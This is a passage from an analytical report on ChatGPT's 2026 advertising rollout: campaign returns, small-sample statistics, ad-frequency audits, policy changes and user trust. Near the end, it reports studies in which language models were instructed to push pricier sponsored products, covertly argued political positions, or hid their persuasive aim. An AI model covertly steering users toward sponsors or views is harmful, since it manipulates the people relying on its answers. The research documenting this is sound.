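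The agency reported a return on ad spend of 3.3 to 6.8, but dividing the revenue by the total spend gives 2.0 to 4.0. The figures may differ because the revenue covers only one week. The agency reported 136,000 weekly impressions, which would cost about $5,640 at its click-through rate and cost per click. Dividing the revenue by that amount gives 3.4 to 6.7, close to the published range. If the revenue does cover only one week, the reported return leaves out about $4,000 of earlier spending and any sales it produced.

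Even at the lower figure, this shop did much better than the companies in the table. The upper figure is twice the lower one because the attribution rules credit different sales to the ads. Both figures may include purchases customers would have made anyway.

Evan Engler, who buys search ads at the same agency, later praised OpenAI's automatic bidding. Engler reported that on its first day, one client's CTR rose 108%, its CPM fell 17% and its CPC fell 19%, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). These figures are inconsistent if they share a baseline, because the changes in CTR and CPM imply that CPC fell about 60% (0.83 / 2.08 = 0.40). Peter Jaffray of Choice OMG publicly asked Engler whether the ads were producing conversions, but Engler did not publicly reply.

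### How little a small test can settle

An advertiser with no leads has not shown that its ads can't produce any. If each click has the same probability p of producing a lead, the chance of getting none from n clicks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a result of zero:

highest plausible lead rate ≈ 3 / number of clicks

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 700 clicks, the limit is 3 / 700, or 0.43%. Workshop Digital's exact count of 739 clicks lowers it to 0.41%.

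By the same rule, the lowest plausible cost per lead is the total spend divided by three, or $773 for Workshop Digital. An agency that earns $30,000 from a typical client might be willing to pay that much for a qualified lead, so the test doesn't rule out a profitable campaign.

Workshop Digital got two qualified leads from Google Search but did not report how many clicks produced them. If Google supplied 739 clicks, as ChatGPT did, its lead rate was two in 739. A ChatGPT campaign with the same true rate and number of clicks would still have about a one-in-seven chance of producing no leads.

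Smaller tests are even less conclusive. Choice OMG's 60 clicks produced no buyers, but the true purchase rate could still be as high as 5%, which would be good for most shops. GrowthLine's client spent $2,550 and got one lead, so the 95% confidence interval for its true cost per lead runs from about $460 to $100,000.

Combining tests narrows the range of plausible results. Workshop Digital, Windmill Strategy and Grow My Ads all advertised marketing services to businesses, and together they spent about $5,000 on 1,090 clicks without a reported conversion. Treated as one campaign, their results suggest a conversion rate below 0.28% and a cost of more than $1,660 per lead. This assumes that the three had similar chances of success, and they did not all count the same kind of conversion.

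However, a small test can rule out a high conversion rate. If SE Ranking's ads had converted as well as Jotform's, their 1,263 clicks would have brought at least 126 sign-ups, but they brought almost none. Chance cannot explain that difference, so the product, the audience or the campaign settings must have mattered.

Small tests also measure clicks more reliably than leads, because clicks are far more common. Workshop Digital compared context hints made of keywords with hints written as conversational questions. The keyword hints brought 421 clicks from 35,512 impressions, and the conversational ones brought 318 from 34,118. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand tests. But OpenAI decided where each ad appeared, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

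### Why one click costs $3 and another $22

In these accounts, the average cost per click ranged from about $3 at Workshop Digital and SE Ranking to nearly $23 for Synter's ads in New Zealand. Search Engine Journal reported that Synter paid $5.10 a click in the United Kingdom, $10.62 in the United States and $17.59 in Australia, though it bought far fewer clicks in Australia and New Zealand than in the other two countries.

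The prices advertisers paid depended partly on their own bids. Grow My Ads found that Ads Manager predicted strong delivery at a bid of $3 but warned that an ad might not run at $2.99. When its ads were slow to appear, Grow My Ads raised its bid to $25 and paid an average of $13. SE Ranking could not have paid that much because it capped its bids at $3 to $4. Windmill Strategy set its limit at $20 but paid only $5.68, perhaps because fewer advertisers wanted to appear in conversations about industrial marketing.

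Reports conflicted on whether clicks cost less when advertisers paid by impression or by click. The agency Brainlabs found in *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that a CPM of about $15 was enough for a narrow subject with no competition, while contested subjects cost up to $60. At a CTR of 0.7%, those prices work out to $2.14 and $8.57 a click. Brainlabs concluded in June that paying for impressions was the cheaper way to get clicks. Jotform found the opposite, and its cost per click fell by a factor of four to five when it switched from impression campaigns to click campaigns.

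Ads Manager does not show what competitors are doing or how many of the available impressions an advertiser won. An advertiser that pays $13 a click therefore can't tell whether the cause is a weak ad, strong competitors or an expensive market, and each problem needs a different remedy. The price can also change for reasons unrelated to the campaign, since OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* warns that improvements to its delivery systems can make spending fluctuate. OpenAI's suggested bid of $3 to $5 doesn't help identify the cause, because it is a starting point and not an average of what advertisers pay.

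Outside companies have published some benchmarks for clicks. *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S.* (Southern, 2026) describes a report based on Similarweb's panel that found average click-through rates above 1% in four countries but not in the United States. Lapis reports rates of 0.73% for the United States and 1.91% for Brazil, the highest of nine countries. The four countries with the highest rates were the newest markets, so novelty may account for some of the clicks.

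SE Ranking's campaign had a click-through rate of 1.30%, nearly twice the average in the four countries where it advertised, but it got almost no sign-ups.

Benchmarks for conversions are less reliable. Lapis cites a projected rate of 1.7% for business software from the marketing firm First Page Sage. At that rate, SE Ranking would have had about 21 conversions. But First Page Sage bases its projections partly on unpaid visits, and companies define conversions differently. First Page Sage's conversion rates for Google ads range from 0.3% to 2.3% by industry, while another company, WordStream, reports a median of 8.18%.

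### Whether search is the wrong comparison

Many agencies argue that advertisers shouldn't judge ChatGPT ads by the standards of Google Search. Someone who searches for "industrial marketing agency" probably wants to find one, while someone who asks ChatGPT why a product isn't selling may not have thought of hiring anyone. Workshop Digital describes ChatGPT ads as a cross between search and social media ads. In *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*, Osmundson (2026) warned in late November that both cheap clicks and Google Search benchmarks can mislead, and recommended judging the ads by qualified leads and sales.

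A low click-through rate (CTR) doesn't directly cost an advertiser anything when it pays by the click. Workshop Digital's CTR was 1.1% on ChatGPT and 5.2% on Google, but its clicks cost 54% less on ChatGPT.

ChatGPT did worse than Meta in a comparison by another agency, Booyah. Its *OpenAI Ads* gives indexes in which 100 is the average across five platforms. ChatGPT scored 95 for CTR, and Meta scored 142. For cost per click, ChatGPT scored 238 and Meta 43, so a click on ChatGPT cost more than five times as much. Booyah also says ChatGPT had a higher CTR than "traditional search", but it based that comparison on Google's Performance Max campaigns, which also buy display and video ads.

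Reports differed on how long visitors from ChatGPT ads stayed on a site. *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (Gray, 2026) reports that, according to the Australian agency WiredCo, they sometimes stayed four times as long as visitors from paid social media. On Windmill Strategy's site, they stayed for an average of 1 minute 29 seconds, about half the average for all visitors.

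The cost of winning a customer is a fairer comparison, because the advertiser could have spent the same money on Google or Meta. But Jaffray pointed out that attribution can distort this figure too, if someone sees an ad in ChatGPT and buys days later through a Google search.

### Why spending can rise while results stay unclear

OpenAI's revenue can grow even if advertisers don't know whether their ads work. Rajeev Nair of Lifesight, a measurement company that also buys ChatGPT ads, told AdExchanger that the company needed about six months of data to model the ads' effects across channels. He expected spending on the ads to stay in test budgets until then.

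OpenAI's revenue from test campaigns can grow even if every test disappoints the advertiser. For example, if 5,000 companies each spend $2,000 in one month and then leave, OpenAI earns $10 million. If 10,000 other companies do the same the next month, it earns $20 million, even though none of the first 5,000 returned.

Some advertisers are paying to start early. Robert Tadros, chief executive of the Australian agency Impressive, told AdNews that "the upside is in being first, not being efficient". Early buyers may learn which ads work before rivals arrive. But a company that waited from June until September could use better bidding and measurement tools and learn from other companies' published tests for free.

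Booyah expects ad prices to fall and Brainlabs expects them to rise, but both say that brands that test the ads early will have an advantage, and conclude that companies should start now. Both agencies sell ad campaign management.

In *Advertise in ChatGPT*, OpenAI also promises new advertisers $500 in advertising credits when they spend $500. OpenAI told AdExchanger that its $1 billion run rate excludes credits. But the rate does include the $500 that an advertiser spends to earn them, so the offer can still raise the rate. If 20,000 new advertisers took up the offer in one month, they would add $10 million in paid spending, about an eighth of the monthly revenue implied by the run rate.

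### Who publishes results, and the wider data

Most of these accounts come from companies with something to sell. Direct Agents' *Inside the ChatGPT Ads Beta* reports a click-through rate of 1% to 2%, a cost per click about 55% below paid search and "real conversions", without saying how many. It also tells readers to start testing immediately, a service the agency offers. Grow My Ads has the opposite incentive because it manages Google campaigns and benefits if clients keep spending there.

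An agency that spends $1,200 of its own money on a failed test can also publish an article about it that makes the agency look honest and experienced, while a large retailer has little reason to tell competitors what it learned. This helps explain why so many of the published failures involve marketing services and business software. These failures are weak evidence about consumer products, which people on free plans may be more likely to buy.

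On November 2, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* that visits from ChatGPT ads earned a fraction of the revenue per visit that paid search visits did, and that most advertisers had no sales from them. This is stronger evidence of weak results than any single campaign, because data covering many advertisers should avoid some of the selection in reports of single campaigns.

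The finding that most advertisers had no sales is weaker evidence of poor performance if many of them bought few clicks. With 50 visits and a true purchase rate of 1%, an advertiser has a 61% chance of making no sales. Lower revenue per visit is stronger evidence, but it can still be acceptable if the visits are cheap enough. At Workshop Digital's prices, a ChatGPT visit would have to bring in 46% as much revenue as a Google visit to give the same return on ad spend.

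## Which ads ChatGPT shows: outside studies of 2026

OpenAI doesn't tell advertisers which conversations their ads appear in. To find out, a group of academics, a reporter at Wired and several companies that sell marketing services or software asked ChatGPT thousands of questions in 2026 and recorded the ads below the answers.

### An audit with 91 simulated accounts

The academics Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* on August 5. The study is a sock puppet audit, which uses simulated accounts to record what a system shows different kinds of user. They used neighborhood demographics to design 91 accounts representing people of different incomes and races, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

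The accounts put 335 prompts to ChatGPT in 127,801 conversations. If every account used every prompt, it ran each one about four times. The researchers collected 3,602 ads, about one for every 35 conversations, from 191 advertisers.

Retailers and information-sector companies placed about 57% of the ads. Most ads promoted a company rather than a particular product, and all were clearly separate from the answer text.

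Ads were sometimes indirectly related to the question. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026), which reused the audit's ads to study ad rankings, gives the example of someone who asked how to build muscle. ChatGPT's answer discussed protein, and the ad below it was for high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company. HelloFresh ads also appeared under questions about recipes and nutrition.

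About two-thirds of the audit's 335 prompts apparently drew ads from one brand or none. Zhang and colleagues needed questions with ads from at least two brands, and found 109 in the audit's data.

### Lower-income accounts saw more ads

The audit found that each extra $1,000 in median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. The odds are the chance of seeing an ad divided by the chance of not seeing one. A reduction of 2% is small, but it compounds over larger differences in income:

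odds ratio over $50,000 = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

For example, if accounts from a neighborhood with a median income of $50,000 saw ads in 4% of conversations, their odds of seeing an ad would be 0.04 / 0.96, or 0.042. In a neighborhood with a median income of $100,000, the odds would be 0.36 times as high, or 0.015, which is an ad rate of 1.5%.

Rounding makes this estimate imprecise, because 0.98 could stand for anything from 0.975 to 0.985.

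| Odds ratio per $1,000 | Odds ratio over $50,000 | Ad rate at $100,000, if it is 4% at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0.28 | 1.2% |
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 1.5% |
| 0.985 | 0.47 | 1.9% |

The table leaves out sampling error, which adds further uncertainty. It also assumes that an extra $1,000 has the same effect in poor neighborhoods as in rich ones.

The finding doesn't show that OpenAI meant to target poorer people. Communicate Online lists other possible explanations, including differences in the simulated conversations and in advertisers' targeting. For example, if a discount chain advertised only in towns where it had shops, lower-income accounts might see more of its ads even though nobody had targeted them by income.

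Chance could also have played a part. OpenAI gave ads to only some eligible users at first. If it switched them on account by account, more of the lower-income accounts might have received them by luck. Running thousands more conversations from the same 91 accounts wouldn't correct the imbalance, but creating more accounts would.

The income gap is probably wider among real users than the audit suggests. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) describe the analysis in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* as covering the free and low-cost plans. People with higher incomes are presumably more likely to pay for a plan without ads, so they would see fewer ads even if OpenAI treated all free accounts alike.

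The audit found no statistically significant relationship between race and the number of ads, and the income pattern held across racial groups. The researchers cautioned that their sample was too small to rule out a racial difference.

*From Scroll to Sale* (2026), a similar study of TikTok, found a weaker income pattern. It ran 24 accounts and used phone price as a stand-in for income. Accounts on more expensive phones received fewer ads, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Age did affect the number of ads, with younger profiles receiving about 5% more than older ones.

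### How well the ads fit the question

SE Ranking, the software company whose own ChatGPT campaign brought almost no sign-ups, tested a much wider range of prompts. On July 23, it gave ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States, about 2,500 in each of 20 categories. Deda (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that ads appeared on 12,974 of them, or 25.94%.

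The company had already tried the same prompts in Google's AI Mode, where 29.45% produced ads, compared with about 26% in ChatGPT. ChatGPT showed one ad at a time, but 71.1% of the ad placements in AI Mode had two side by side, so AI Mode showed about 50 ads per 100 prompts.

To check relevance, SE Ranking used embeddings to measure how close each ad was in meaning to the prompt and the answer. It then paired the ads with random prompts and measured again. It counted an ad as off topic only if its real score fell within the range that random pairs normally produce. By this test, 14.35% of the ads (about 1,860) had no topical link to the prompt.

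| Category | ChatGPT prompts with an ad | AI Mode prompts with an ad | ChatGPT ads that were off topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 14.96% | 50.4% | 4% |
| Healthcare | 28.69% | 2.64% | 5% |
| Relationships | 12.76% | 29.8% | 51.1% |
| News & Politics | 28.76% | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| All 20 categories | 25.94% | 29.45% | 14.35% |

ChatGPT showed an ad for Quince, which sells clothing and jewelry, after a prompt about the best dating apps for a serious relationship. After a prompt about subscribing to the Star-Ledger, a newspaper, it showed an ad for an electricity supplier in Texas.

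The 14.35% figure depends on where SE Ranking set the cutoff between related and random ads. An ad can also score low despite a useful connection, such as the one between muscle and meal kits, although including the answer's text in the comparison should help in such cases. Deda thinks the true share is higher because a manual review found more ads that passed the test but didn't suit the question.

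In *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), the marketing agency Seer Interactive rated ads from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the answer above them. Over about two weeks in July, the share of ads with no meaningful connection to the answer fell from 22% to 4%. The share that were fully on topic also fell, from 50% to 38%, and the average score slipped from 3.39 to 3.29. The agency concluded that alignment was improving, despite the lower average.

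Context hints, in which advertisers describe suitable conversations for their ads, may explain some of the loose matches. Zhang and colleagues tested hints with their own ranking systems, not OpenAI's. They ranked the same ads for the same question with and without hints for one of them. The hints moved that ad up by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places, depending on the dataset, and made it 5 to 14 percentage points more likely to come first.

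Zhang and colleagues measured rankings but did not independently check whether the ads that rose were relevant. The competing ads had no hints, so an advertiser would probably gain less in a real auction where its rivals also write hints.

### A few advertisers took much of the space

SE Ranking found 1,159 advertisers, but the comparison site BestMoney accounted for at least 13.56% of the ads. In some categories, a single company had more than half of the ads. The grocery delivery company Hungryroot had 79.92% in Food & Beverage, Booking.com had 62.57% in Travel, and the investment app Robinhood had 52.24% in Finance.

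These shares depend heavily on the prompts. With more questions about baking equipment and fewer about meal delivery, Hungryroot's share might have been much smaller. The sample also covered only a small part of the market, since OpenAI reported tens of thousands of advertisers five weeks later.

Seer Interactive found that comparison sites and similar middlemen placed 11.6% of the ads it recorded. When prompts named one of its clients' brands, the brand's own ad appeared in 7.3% of the responses, up from 2.2% about two weeks earlier. In one case, a competitor ran an ad telling users to look beyond the brand they had asked about.

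The agency advises companies to claim these prompts before their rivals do. It runs ChatGPT campaigns for clients, so it gains if companies take the advice. SE Ranking has a similar interest, because it sells a tool that lets companies choose prompts and see which competitors advertise on them.

### Why the counts of ad frequency differ so much

Published estimates of how often ChatGPT shows ads run from under 1% to 77%.

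| Date in 2026 | Who counted | What they counted | Share with an ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| About February 20 | Adthena | Responses to more than 500 prompts | 0.8% |
| March | Wired | Questions in new conversations, on the mobile app | About 20% |
| March 30 to April 13 | Similarweb | Real users' conversations | 1.5% |
| Published June 15 | Evertune | More than 400,000 responses | About 13% |
| July | Seer Interactive | Responses to prompts tracked for clients | 77% |
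| July 23 | SE Ranking | Commercial prompts | 25.94% |
| Published August 5 | Lurie and colleagues | Conversations from simulated accounts | 2.8% |
| Published September 23 | Southern | Video gaming chats on desktop | 47% |

The March row comes from Wired's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*, and the June row comes from *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* by Evertune, which sells an AI marketing platform. The September row comes from Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026). The rate for Lurie and colleagues is the number of ads divided by the number of conversations.

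Part of the range is due to OpenAI showing far more ads in the summer than in February. The audit's low rate looks more like the counts from the first months of the test than those from July, which suggests the researchers collected at least some of their data early.

Wired saw ads about thirteen times as often as Similarweb's panel did, probably because of the accounts each used. Wired's reporter used an account that was already receiving ads, while a panel also includes people who had no ads yet and subscribers who never see them. If one panel member in ten receives ads, and sees them in 20% of conversations, the rate for the whole panel is 2%. Timing can't explain the difference, because the two measurements were taken within a few weeks of each other.

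The type of prompt also affects how often ads appear. SE Ranking asked only commercial questions, whereas ordinary users also ask for help with homework and emails. Suppose that 10% of someone's prompts are commercial and bring up ads 26% of the time, while the rest do so 1% of the time. The overall rate is then 3.5%, even though commercial prompts bring up ads as often as they did in SE Ranking's test.

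A study that counts whole chats will find a higher rate than one that counts responses, because a long chat has more chances to show an ad. If each response has probability p of carrying an ad, the chance of at least one ad in n responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Evertune found ads in 6.7% of responses about games. At that rate, a chat with nine responses has a 46% chance of showing an ad, very close to the 47% that Southern reported for gaming chats. (The true rate per response had probably risen by September, so shorter chats could give the same result.)

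Floodlight (2026) ran 550 queries over three weeks and reported that most categories had no ads. The average ad rate can still be well above zero if the ads are concentrated in a few subjects.

Seer Interactive's 77% is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others. Subject matter doesn't fully explain the difference. Seer's clients' prompts are heavily commercial, and software and cybersecurity companies placed over a third of the ads, but SE Ranking found ads on only 37.68% of business prompts and 28.76% of technology prompts in the same month.

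Seer Interactive also revised its figures after publication, changing the starting share of responses with ads from 7.1% to 38%. It describes the increase to 77% as 34 percentage points, but the difference between 38% and 77% is 39 points. The figures support a rise during July, but another source would need to confirm the exact rate.

### Ads on health and political prompts

At the launch in February, OpenAI said ads could not appear near topics such as health, mental health and politics. It had changed the rules by July, when SE Ranking found ads on more than a quarter of its prompts in both Healthcare and News & Politics. Under the February wording, these results would look like widespread violations.

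| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Ads cannot appear near health, mental health or politics |
| April | OpenAI stops blocking medical, legal and financial advice by default, but still blocks sensitive conversations |
| By June | The list of sensitive contexts includes "mental and personal health conversations" |
| July | OpenAI reworks its sections on health and finance |
| August 10 | Health and finance advertisers are eligible after individual review |

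*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) is the source for the April change. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, which compared archived copies of the policy, is the source for the June entry, and Relevant Audience's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Health and Finance* (2026) is the source for the last two. OpenAI had said in February that it would "expand responsibly" as its safeguards matured, so a looser policy was not a surprise. But Search Engine Journal pointed out that OpenAI's launch announcement no longer describes how the rules work.

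Under the rules in force in July, whether an ad was allowed on a health prompt depended on the conversation. A request for the best electric toothbrush is commercial and not very personal. OpenAI says it keeps ads out of conversations in which someone describes symptoms of depression and asks for help. SE Ranking sorted its prompts by category, not sensitivity, so its 28.69% figure does not show how often OpenAI broke its own rule.

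The figure for politics is even less informative, because many of the prompts in News & Politics were about subscriptions to newspapers and newsletters. The category's leading advertiser was Stannp, a platform for sending mail, probably because the system linked subscriptions with post. Ads for bulk mail are a poor match for people who want a newspaper, but they aren't evidence of ads in political discussions.

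OpenAI also has separate rules on who may advertise. Robinhood already had more than half of the Finance ads on July 23, so at least one financial company was advertising before the August announcement. About 95% of the ads on healthcare prompts were related to the prompt's topic, so many of those advertisers were probably selling health-related products. Some products of that kind may never have been restricted.

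Relevant Audience warns that SE Ranking's healthcare figure is not a like-for-like comparison of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Google bars ads in sensitive categories, including healthcare, from its AI Overviews, and may well apply similar limits in AI Mode. The tenfold gap is good evidence that people see more ads around commercial health questions in ChatGPT than in AI Mode, but not that either company follows its own policy more closely.

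OpenAI's help page says that it does not allow ads in sensitive chats. Researchers could test this rule by simulating clearly sensitive conversations on accounts that normally see ads. If 300 such conversations produced no ads, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Even a handful of ads would be more informative than SE Ranking's total, because the rule allows none.

### Whether ads affect the answers above them

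Two of the studies checked how often an advertiser also appeared in the answer above its ad.

| | SE Ranking, ChatGPT | Seer Interactive, ChatGPT | SE Ranking, AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser's site among the cited sources | 3.63% | 3.3% | 11.53% |
| Advertiser named in the answer | 4.44% | 5.4% | Not reported |

The two sets of ChatGPT figures are similar even though the companies used different prompts. If OpenAI routinely mentioned advertisers in answers in return for buying ads, the overlap between advertisers and the brands mentioned would be much larger. The results are therefore evidence that OpenAI isn't violating the answer independence rule in this most blatant way.

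The two companies' data can't rule out a smaller effect, because neither company measured how often ChatGPT cites the same brands when they have no ad. If that rate were 1.8%, for example, advertisers would be getting twice as many citations as usual. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* concluded that buying an ad doesn't appear to make a brand significantly more likely to feature in the answer, but the data doesn't compare the same brands with and without ads.

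A higher citation rate for advertisers would not prove that ads influence citations either. OpenAI matches ads to the conversation, so a hotel-booking site will tend to advertise under questions about hotels, where ChatGPT might cite it anyway. The same applies to AI Mode. Google's higher overlap could come from answers with more sources or from advertisers with more popular websites.

Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing answers from accounts with and without ads. They would need about 7,000 answers in each group to reliably detect a rise in brand mentions from 4% to 5%. That is practical, since SE Ranking collected more than 50,000 answers in a day. The comparison would still miss a change that OpenAI made for all accounts.

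Laboratory experiments show that language models can favor sponsors if a company instructs them to. Wu and colleagues gently instructed 23 models to promote a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most recommended it, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The experiment did not involve ChatGPT's ad system, but it shows that keeping ChatGPT's answers independent of ads depends on OpenAI's choices, because the models don't reliably resist such instructions.

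Hidden advertising would also be hard to find. Ines Zelch, a researcher at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, says in Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) that her team's software is good at detecting product placements in AI-written text. But the team has tested it only on artificial examples. Zelch thinks it is even harder to detect attempts to influence people over weeks or months without naming a product.

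### What data researchers can get

Zhang and colleagues took real ChatGPT ads from the audit's data and two third-party libraries. After they removed incomplete and duplicate entries, the two libraries provided only 67 ads in total, mostly from India. Their reliance on these collections suggests that OpenAI offers researchers no public archive.

Companies also run private trackers, but their coverage can change from week to week. In an index by Writesonic (2026), the United Kingdom's share of ChatGPT ads was 0.0% one week in November and 2.3% the next. OpenAI had extended ads to the United Kingdom months earlier, so the increase probably came from a change in what the tracker collected. The index's figure for the United States, 74.2%, is equally hard to interpret as a share of all ChatGPT ads.

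The European Union's Digital Services Act could make better data available. Article 26 requires online platforms to label ads and say who paid for them. Articles 39 and 40 apply only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. Article 39 requires these services to keep a searchable public library of their ads, including who paid, when the ads ran and how many people they reached. Article 40 lets approved researchers request further data.

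An ad library would give researchers a much better count of advertisers than SE Ranking's sample does. But it would not include the conversations, so researchers couldn't tell whether a mattress ad appeared under a question about back pain or one about depression. OpenAI could publish the share of ads shown in each type of conversation without releasing anyone's chats, and outsiders could then compare those figures with their own tests.

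## How ads affect users' trust and use of assistants

OpenAI needs people to keep using ChatGPT while it shows them more ads. The company said three times in 2026 that the ads were not putting users off, but it published almost no data to support the claim. In surveys, many people say they dislike the idea of ads in assistants. Laboratory experiments have mostly tested kinds of ad that OpenAI doesn't sell.

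### OpenAI's claims

On March 26, six weeks into the test, OpenAI said it was seeing "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users were closing few of the ads. In June its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said that 50% fewer users were closing ads than in February, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions*. On August 31 OpenAI said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong" throughout the rollout.

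OpenAI did not publish the questions it asked, how many people answered, or the actual rate at which people closed ads. It also didn't say whether it compared people who saw ads with a randomly chosen group who did not. Without such a group, steady trust doesn't show that the ads had no effect, because a better model could have made up for annoyance at them.

The meaning of "no impact" depends on how small a change OpenAI could have detected. Suppose 80% of users normally say they trust ChatGPT, and OpenAI surveys n people with ads and n people without. The smallest difference it would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

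smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

With 1,000 people in each group, the smallest difference the survey could reliably detect is 5 percentage points, so it would probably miss a fall in trust from 80% to 77%. With 100,000 in each group, it could detect a difference of half a point.

Most users had also seen few ads by March, when OpenAI said that fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. If a fifth of the group with ads had seen one, and their trust fell by 10 points, trust across the whole group would fall by only 2 points. The March claim about trust is therefore weak evidence about people who see ads every day.

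The choice of measure also matters, because a company that tracks only trust and current use can miss other effects on users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) provides an example that did not involve ads. Some of the experiment's 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued for a political position. They trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, but they were more likely to find it biased, and less willing to keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

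### Why people might close fewer ads

OpenAI treats the fall in dismissals as a sign that its ads have become more relevant, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says ChatGPT users are dismissing ads 50% less often since February* (2026). The ads may well be more relevant, but the dismissal rate could have halved even if they had stayed the same.

One possible reason users don't dismiss ads is that they habitually ignore them. A MediaPost columnist described noticing ads in ChatGPT, getting back to work, and being unable to say what they were for. Users like this lower the dismissal rate without finding the ads useful.

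The people who most dislike ads can switch them off, upgrade or leave, so the share of ads that users close can fall even if nobody's opinion of the ads changes. For example, if 10% of users close 11% of the ads they see and everyone else closes 1%, the overall rate is 2%. If the first group switches ads off, the rate falls to 1%.

OpenAI was also showing ads to a different audience by June than in February. The February rate came from the small group of Americans who got ads first, and they may have closed ads more often because the ads were new. cloro (2026), which tracks ChatGPT's ads, found that ads took about eight weeks after launch to become common and appeared in roughly half of its US, Canadian and Australian samples by early July.

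Users can close a smaller share of ads and still be more annoyed. Someone who sees 10 ads a week and closes 2% of them closes one every five weeks. If that person later sees 40 a week and closes 1%, they close one every two and a half weeks.

### What people say about ads

In an Ipsos survey, 63% of US adults said ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, and 36% said ads would simplify shopping (Ipsos, *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*). Ipsos surveyed 1,085 people online on January 27 and 28, before ChatGPT had ads, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points (EMARKETER, *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust*, 2026).

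Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* splits the 63% into 27% who agreed strongly and 36% who agreed somewhat. Another 24% disagreed. EMARKETER reported that just under a quarter thought ads would have "the opposite effect", but those who disagreed may have expected no change in their trust.

Many Americans in the survey were wary of the idea, but the survey did not measure their reactions to the ads OpenAI later sold. Only a little over half of respondents had ever used an AI chat program. Ipsos also described OpenAI's plan as "putting paid placement in the ChatGPT responses", whereas OpenAI puts its ads below the answer. Respondents who imagined companies paying to appear among ChatGPT's recommendations had good reason to expect to trust those recommendations less.

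Other surveys asked different questions and got different answers. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that most consumers would accept ads in return for free access. Zappi, which sells consumer research, surveyed 1,000 Americans who already use assistants and found that they did not automatically object to ads, but that trust became fragile if ads interfered with recommendations. When Cint, another research company, asked how an ad in an AI chat would affect people's views on buying, 32% answered positively and 27% negatively.

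*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 48 people in April 2025. Of these, 31 called ads in AI answers unacceptable, and only two called them acceptable. The sample is very small, and few people could have seen such an ad at the time.

These results are compatible, because someone can trust a free product less and still prefer it to paying. Switching assistants also takes more effort than complaining in a survey, since it means giving up saved chats and learning a new tool. Digiday's *As ChatGPT’s growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* pointed out that people who move to Google's Gemini may only be delaying ads, because Gemini may get them too.

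A loss of trust may also be too narrow to affect how often people use ChatGPT. Someone might stop believing its advice on mattresses but still use it to practice French. OpenAI's user count would stay the same, though fewer people might click on the ads.

### Ads woven into the answer

The gap between what people say and how they react also appears within a single experiment. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. The researchers divided them into six groups of about 30, three for each of two language models. For each model, one group saw no ads, one saw unlabeled ads written into the answers, and one saw the same kind of ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer.

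About half of the people in the labeled groups did not notice the link, and only four clicked it. Many participants noticed brand names without realizing they were ads, and some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Among people using the stronger model, GPT-4o, both groups with ads rated the chatbot more helpful and credible than the group without ads did.

The participants gave those ratings before the researchers mentioned advertising. When the researchers later asked about it, many called ads in chatbots manipulative or intrusive. One participant had found a promotion for Canva in the middle of a cover letter.

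Each group had about 30 people, so moderate differences in the ratings could be due to chance, and the apparent preference for answers with ads needs a larger test. The researchers also put an ad in every answer that was even remotely relevant to the product, averaging nearly eight ads per conversation. OpenAI's system shows ads less often and does not rewrite the answer to fit them.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 2,012 people, who each chose an e-book they could keep. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

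| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| The chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The chatbot argued for them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The chatbot argued for them and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

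(The last column is an average accuracy score that counts people who noticed no bias as zero.)

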